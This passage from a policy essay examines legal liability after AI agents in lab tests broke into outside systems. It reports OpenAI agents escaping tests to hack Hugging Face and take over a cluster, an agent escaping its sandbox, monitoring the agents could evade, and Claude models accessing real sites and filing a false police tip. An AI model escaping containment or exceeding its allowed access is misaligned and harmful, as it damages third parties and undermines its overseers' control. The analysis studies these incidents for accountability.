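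Stopping that run would not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of tests that began on 8 July. Whoever allowed testing to resume made a decision at least as important. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for the response did not know at the time about the message board, which its on-call staff had identified a week earlier. Blaming only the on-call staff would make them a moral crumple zone, because the company had no reliable way to pass on what they knew.

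Nobody at OpenAI interrupted the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face made the intrusion public, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and announced it on 21 July. Even on 19 July, OpenAI responded more slowly than the agents acted. They gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters between the alert and the shutdown.

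These facts about OpenAI's staff come almost entirely from OpenAI. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days on site, took no payment and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but their scope excluded the earlier incidents and the company's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. The investigators are a good independent source on what the agents did, but not on why people let the agents continue.

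In June the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also building a system to end a test if nobody responds to the alert, which would cover IMDA's example of an approver who can't be reached.

In October METR reported that in July agents could have evaded OpenAI's internal monitoring in several ways, and that the monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI had announced in August that it now required monitoring of a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning and evaluations. The requirement applied whenever the model used tools and was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in.

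More monitoring does not guarantee a quick response. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped its sandbox during training. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is right, the two-hour delay was in acting on the alert, and better detection would not have shortened it.

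### Anthropic's agents on real websites

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mistake at Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. Claude was supposed to be in a simulated environment but had a real internet connection, and it got into the systems by fairly simple means, such as guessing weak passwords.

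So, unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to defeat a barrier, and Anthropic had a partner, Irregular, that could share the responsibility. Irregular would have to explain the connection. Anthropic would have to explain why it did not check the connection before starting a hacking test, and why it did not notice the intrusions until it reviewed the transcripts.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, during both evaluations and internal use. In one case, in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had good reason to object, because only Anthropic was in a position to know that a machine had written the tip. Hugging Face could see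 that somebody had broken in, but a false tip looks much like a real one, and police who took it seriously could have spent weeks investigating the wrong person.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is the kind of fixed limit preferred in Singapore's framework. It would have prevented the false tip if that came from an evaluation, but it makes the tests less realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more selective control. A classifier checks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the agent stops whether or not anyone answers the alert.

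### Lawsuits without the victim

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim against OpenAI, but it has indicated that it will not take legal action. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. Intent would matter little in a negligence claim, but a company can decide for its own reasons not to sue a company it works with, and no court then decides the question of liability.

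Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued instead on 29 September. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computer systems without permission. LASST relies on California's computer-access law and argues that the state's unfair competition law lets it sue.

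According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible as "both the developer and deployer" of the AI. It also cites AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

That statute may help LASST less than it seems to. LASST alleges that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems "knowingly and without permission". Even if OpenAI can't blame its agents' autonomy, LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knew, and OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion a week after it ended. The statute also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI has hacked it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

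California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, a danger to the community at large. With these claims, he does not need to find a willing victim and can rely on a pattern of conduct. He alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of those incidents public. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

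Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Events before the July tests support him, because OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet and used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May and June. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be an argument about fairness, but it also supports Bonta's claim, because a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee.

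OpenAI also emphasises that it published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state's case draws on the company's own disclosures, which illustrates Ramakrishnan's point that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating. If Bonta is right about the 80 incidents, however, OpenAI did not voluntarily disclose most of them.

The penalties California is seeking are modest for a company of OpenAI's size. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. The total would be $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, or $3.5 million if each of the 700 attacking agents counted as one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order to change how it tests its models, which could cost far more. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public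 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported on 17 November that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law or created a nuisance.

Neither suit names an individual executive. Florida's case against OpenAI does name its chief executive, Sam Altman, but the state filed it on 1 June, before the break-in, and it concerns ChatGPT. Its claims include negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices (PPC Land, 2026). By November at least eight states were suing over harm they attributed to the chatbot. Florida's case could show whether a court will hold an executive personally liable for decisions about an AI product. It would be less relevant to the break-in, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never sold. Strict liability for defective products fits the incident badly for the same reason. Members of Congress have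 also proposed bills.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter when it reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the answers.

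The main legal question is whether the AI Act applies to a model that is still being tested, since the Act exempts some research before a product reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer's duties would depend on whether its containment worked. A company could take no precautions without breaking any rule until an agent had already escaped.

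The Commission has a better argument in Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them, and to report serious incidents. Those duties make sense only if they begin before a model escapes. But the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until August, almost three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so OpenAI could argue that the power to fine does not cover the incident.

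## American bills and supplier contracts: two opposite ways to divide liability

American prosecutors face a different difficulty with the break-in at Hugging Face, because the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), generally requires intent or knowledge. A company whose agent breaks into a server may have neither. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies that build or run AI agents liable for hacking. At the end of October Meta made its business customers "solely responsible" for the mistakes of its AI features. The law firm Dickinson Wright's analysis *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes businesses as caught between the bill and Meta's terms.

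### Hacking that nobody intended

To bring a CFAA case, federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' intrusion only afterwards. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

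He is probably right, but the replacement changes the legal position. American courts can attribute an employee's intent to a company if the employee was doing their job and meant to benefit the company. When an agent acts on its own, a court may have no person's intent to attribute to the company.

The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agent hacked somebody could plead ignorance, because the whole industry now knows it can happen. His argument supports a finding of recklessness or carelessness better than one of intent, because a company can know that agents sometimes hack without knowing that one of them is inside a particular server. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not rely on the CFAA as it stands, and he is unsure that amending it would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

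Victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue under the CFAA, but they too generally have to show that the access was intentional.

### What the Hawley–Murphy bill would require

The bill has separate tests for developers and operators, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack but failed to implement reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Dickinson Wright uses "operator" to mean the deployer, the business that turned the agent on and gave it credentials.

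For the largest developers, the first half of the bills' test is easy to meet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was evaluating how well they could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing they might be capable of it. Most cases would therefore depend on the safeguards. As MeriTalk describes the test, the absence of safeguards is part of the wrong, so in a criminal trial the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were missing, and the developer would not have to prove that it had been careful.

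The words "had reason to know" also broaden the test. In a newspaper article before the announcement, Hawley wrote of charging companies that *know* their agents are capable of crimes, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. Under that narrower test, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous behaviour, which is Ramakrishnan's worry about liability in general. They would gain much less from avoiding testing under the broader one.

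The operator's test is harder to interpret. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, a definition that is hard to apply to software. If the agent must be reckless, a firm could be guilty merely because it knew it was running an agent, as nearly every deployer does. Hawley's article suggests instead that the *user* must have deployed the agent recklessly. On that reading, a furniture maker that bought an ordinary office agent would be unlikely to face charges, but one that ignored warnings about earlier break-ins could.

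Hawley wants heavier criminal penalties, and Murphy says the heads of big AI companies would "face prison time". The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general ask a court to stop a developer or operator from hacking. In a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim does not want to sue, that power would work better than the unfair competition and nuisance claims that California's attorney general has had to use.

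The bill covers only hacking. It would probably not have applied to PocketOS, whose agent deleted the company's own data with a valid token, and it would not cover a forged invoice or a false tip to the police.

### A defence that California has removed

California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by blaming the system's autonomy. It removes only that defence, and the claimant must still prove the rest of the case. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, overstates the statute's effect by describing it as assigning liability to the deploying firm.

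The elements of a negligence claim include a duty of care, carelessness and a causal link to the harm, as in Singapore's test case. The defendant can still argue that somebody else was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

A firm could still raise its agent's autonomy indirectly, by arguing that nobody could have predicted the agent's break-in. That is close to arguing that the agent acted by itself, so courts will have to separate the two arguments.

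### Other bills, other people protected

Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin had already introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, it would classify AI systems as products, so that people they harm could bring product liability claims. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes "failure to exercise reasonable care" as one ground for holding a developer liable. A deployer would mainly be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict how far developers can limit their liability in contracts with deployers.

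Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act addresses whether an agent is loyal to its user. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that the June draft covered agents that consumers authorise to deal with large online platforms, those with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers. For example, a customer could send her own shopping agent to Amazon. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to act in her interests.

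FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* lists the duties the bill would place on companies that provide AI agents. They would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, act as a prudent person would, and keep real-time records that the user can review. They could not pass their authority to another agent without the user's specific consent. No contract could waive their fiduciary-like duties, which resemble a trustee's.

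These rules would have helped the shopper whose assistant left out the word "women's" when it passed on her shoe order, because she would have had to agree to the handoff and could have checked the record. The rules would do much less for a stranger whose server the assistant broke into, although a platform could block an agent that repeatedly enabled malicious activity.

| Measure | Who could be liable | What the other side must show | Status in early December 2026 |
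|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Developer: reason to know the agent could hack, and no reasonable safeguards. Operator: knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever the existing law requires | In force |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | For example, a lack of reasonable care that caused the harm | Introduced in September 2025 |
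| AI AGENT Act | Providers of consumers' agents | A breach of a duty in the bill | Introduced on 21 July 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Companies that make or offer a chatbot | An injury to a user from using the chatbot | Approved by one committee |

Only the New Jersey bill clearly imposes strict liability on everyone it covers. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* explains that a provider would be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care and had no contract with the user. But the rule covers only injuries to users, so it would not help third parties. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

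None of the federal bills has become law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### "Solely responsible"

Suppliers can change their contracts without waiting for Congress. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) finds that under many technology agreements the customer bears the risk of what an agent does. The supplier typically provides the software "as is" and disclaims responsibility for its accuracy and reliability. One of the firm's examples is an agent that wrongly authorises a payment to a supplier. Under such terms, the furniture maker that paid the forged invoice could expect little compensation from the agent's developer.

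Meta's Commercial Terms, as revised from 30 October 2026, are unusually blunt in assigning risk to customers. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes them as stating that AI features "may make mistakes" and that customers "assume any and all risks". A business accepts the terms by continuing to use Meta's products. If it disagrees, it must stop using those products for business.

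The clause also covers features that Meta turns on itself, according to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026). Earlier wording made advertisers responsible for AI output when they *chose* to use Meta's tools. Advertising agencies now complain that these tools have added unrequested links, translations and images to live advertisements, and at least one agency has pulled its advertisements to remove the changes. The usual reason for holding a deployer responsible, that it decided to give the software some autonomy, is weak when the supplier made that decision.

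Meta also has separate terms for its Business Agents, which can answer a company's customers on WhatsApp. The terms require the company to indemnify Meta, meaning reimburse it for claims and legal fees that arise from the company's use of the agent. They also exclude Meta's liability for lost profits and several other kinds of loss. If Air Canada had used such an agent and Jake Moffatt had sued Meta as well, the airline might have had to pay Meta's legal fees.

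Other large suppliers also limit their liability, though not necessarily this far. Reworked reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic disclaim warranties on accuracy, exclude consequential losses and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. OpenAI also promises to defend its business customers against some intellectual property claims, but a break-in would not normally lead to such a claim.

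Splunk sells software for monitoring computer systems. According to PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, its terms require the customer to review and approve the AI agent's actions, and to indemnify Splunk for claims that result from a failure to do so. Splunk remains liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. This division is more reasonable than Meta's, but only if the customer can review the actions properly. A supervisor with 18 seconds per request would formally satisfy the contract but still miss most of the harmful requests.

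Suppliers can't remove every customer right by contract. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points to a rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act that lets customers reverse certain mistaken transactions if they had no chance to correct the error. A disclaimer can't override this rule, which helps with an unwanted purchase but not with a security breach.

### One break-in, three contracts

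Suppose the furniture maker is in California and pays a supplier $500 a month for an office agent. An employee asks the agent to find the earliest delivery slot for an urgent order. A local freight company's website shows no free slots for a week. The agent finds an administrator's password that somebody left online, logs in and moves another customer's booking. This crashes the system for two days and costs the freight company $200,000.

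The freight company can sue both the furniture maker and the supplier, whatever the contract between them says. Under AB 316, neither defendant can use the agent's autonomy as a defense. The freight company still has to show that each was careless, for example because the supplier let its agent use any password it came across and the furniture maker let it browse unsupervised. It must also overcome American courts' reluctance to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases. The Hawley–Murphy bill would give it another way to sue the supplier, without having to prove intent.

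Suppose the freight company wins against both. The court finds the supplier 70 per cent responsible and the furniture maker 30 per cent, and lets the freight company collect the full amount from either. How much each of the two companies finally pays then depends on their contract, assuming a court enforces it.

| Contract | If the freight company collects from the furniture maker | If it collects from the supplier |
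|---|---|---|
| No term on liability | Furniture maker $60,000; supplier $140,000 | Furniture maker $60,000; supplier $140,000 |
| Supplier's liability to its customer capped at 12 months' fees ($6,000) | Furniture maker $194,000; supplier $6,000 | Furniture maker $60,000; supplier $140,000 |
| Customer indemnifies the supplier | Furniture maker $200,000; supplier nothing | Furniture maker $200,000 plus the supplier's legal fees; supplier nothing |

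The freight company receives $200,000 in every case. With a cap, the split between the furniture maker and the supplier depends on which of them the freight company collects from. With an indemnity, the furniture maker bears the whole loss either way, although the court held the supplier mostly to blame.

An indemnity is worth only what the customer can pay. If the furniture maker had only $50,000, the supplier would still have to compensate the freight company and would bear the remaining $150,000 of the loss. The National Law Review also cautions that an indemnity may be unenforceable, depending on its wording, the claim and the applicable law. Courts often want clear language before they make one company pay for another's carelessness.

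The bill and the contracts conflict less than they appear to, because the law determines what an outsider can claim, while the contract determines which company bears the cost. Unless Congress also restricted indemnities, the Hawley–Murphy bill could make it easier to sue suppliers but still leave their customers paying the damages, though a supplier could not transfer a prison sentence to a customer. The AI LEAD Act's restriction on contract terms would do more to keep the cost with the developer.

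### Who should bear the cost

Hawley supports developer liability because he predicts that AI companies would take more care in how they train their models if they had to pay for the damage. The supplier in the example could protect every customer and every outsider by stopping its agent from using passwords it finds, while the furniture maker could protect only itself, by restricting its own agent or not using one.

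In other cases the deployer has more control, as PocketOS had over the tokens its agent could access. If developers had to pay for all damage, deployers would have little reason to limit their agents' access to what each task requires.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, argues that whoever commits the act should be liable, and compares the bill to blaming a car maker for a robbery because the thieves drove its car. That is a good objection where a user tells an agent to hack somebody, but it does not apply to the freight company, where the agent broke in by itself and nobody at the furniture maker wanted it to.

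Suppliers also tend to know more about how their agents fail because they can see incidents across many customers, while the National Law Review notes that the customer sees the least of how the model behaves. Suppliers answer that customers should supervise their own agents, but Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). If he is right, a contract that relies on the customer's review relies on a safeguard that will often fail.

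Insurance could spread the cost, but deployers may struggle to get it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A furniture maker whose insurer adopted one might have no cover for its promise to indemnify its supplier, unless another policy, such as one for cyber risks, applied.

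A large supplier can pool the risk across its customers more easily. But one fault in a model could cause thousands of break-ins in the same week, the kind of loss insurers like least. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that legal and technology experts have discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires nuclear plant operators to buy insurance and share the cost of a very large accident. That would protect outsiders even if the company responsible went bankrupt. However, small developers might be unable to afford the premiums, and it may be unclear who should buy the policy when several people have modified an open-source model.

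Opponents of developer liability worry most about innovation. RedState argues that heavy penalties would slow American companies in their competition with China, and the White House has preferred voluntary pledges that it calls "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal objects that companies could decide they are no longer bound by these pledges.

The concern about innovation is reasonable, but it also applies to deployer liability. A furniture maker that risks $200,000 or more for a tool costing $6,000 a year may not use it, or may limit it to tasks where it saves little. A developer can make its agent safer, charge more or leave out the most dangerous capabilities. But its customers usually have to accept the agent as it is, so a contract that makes them pay for faults in the model puts the cost on the companies least able to fix those faults.
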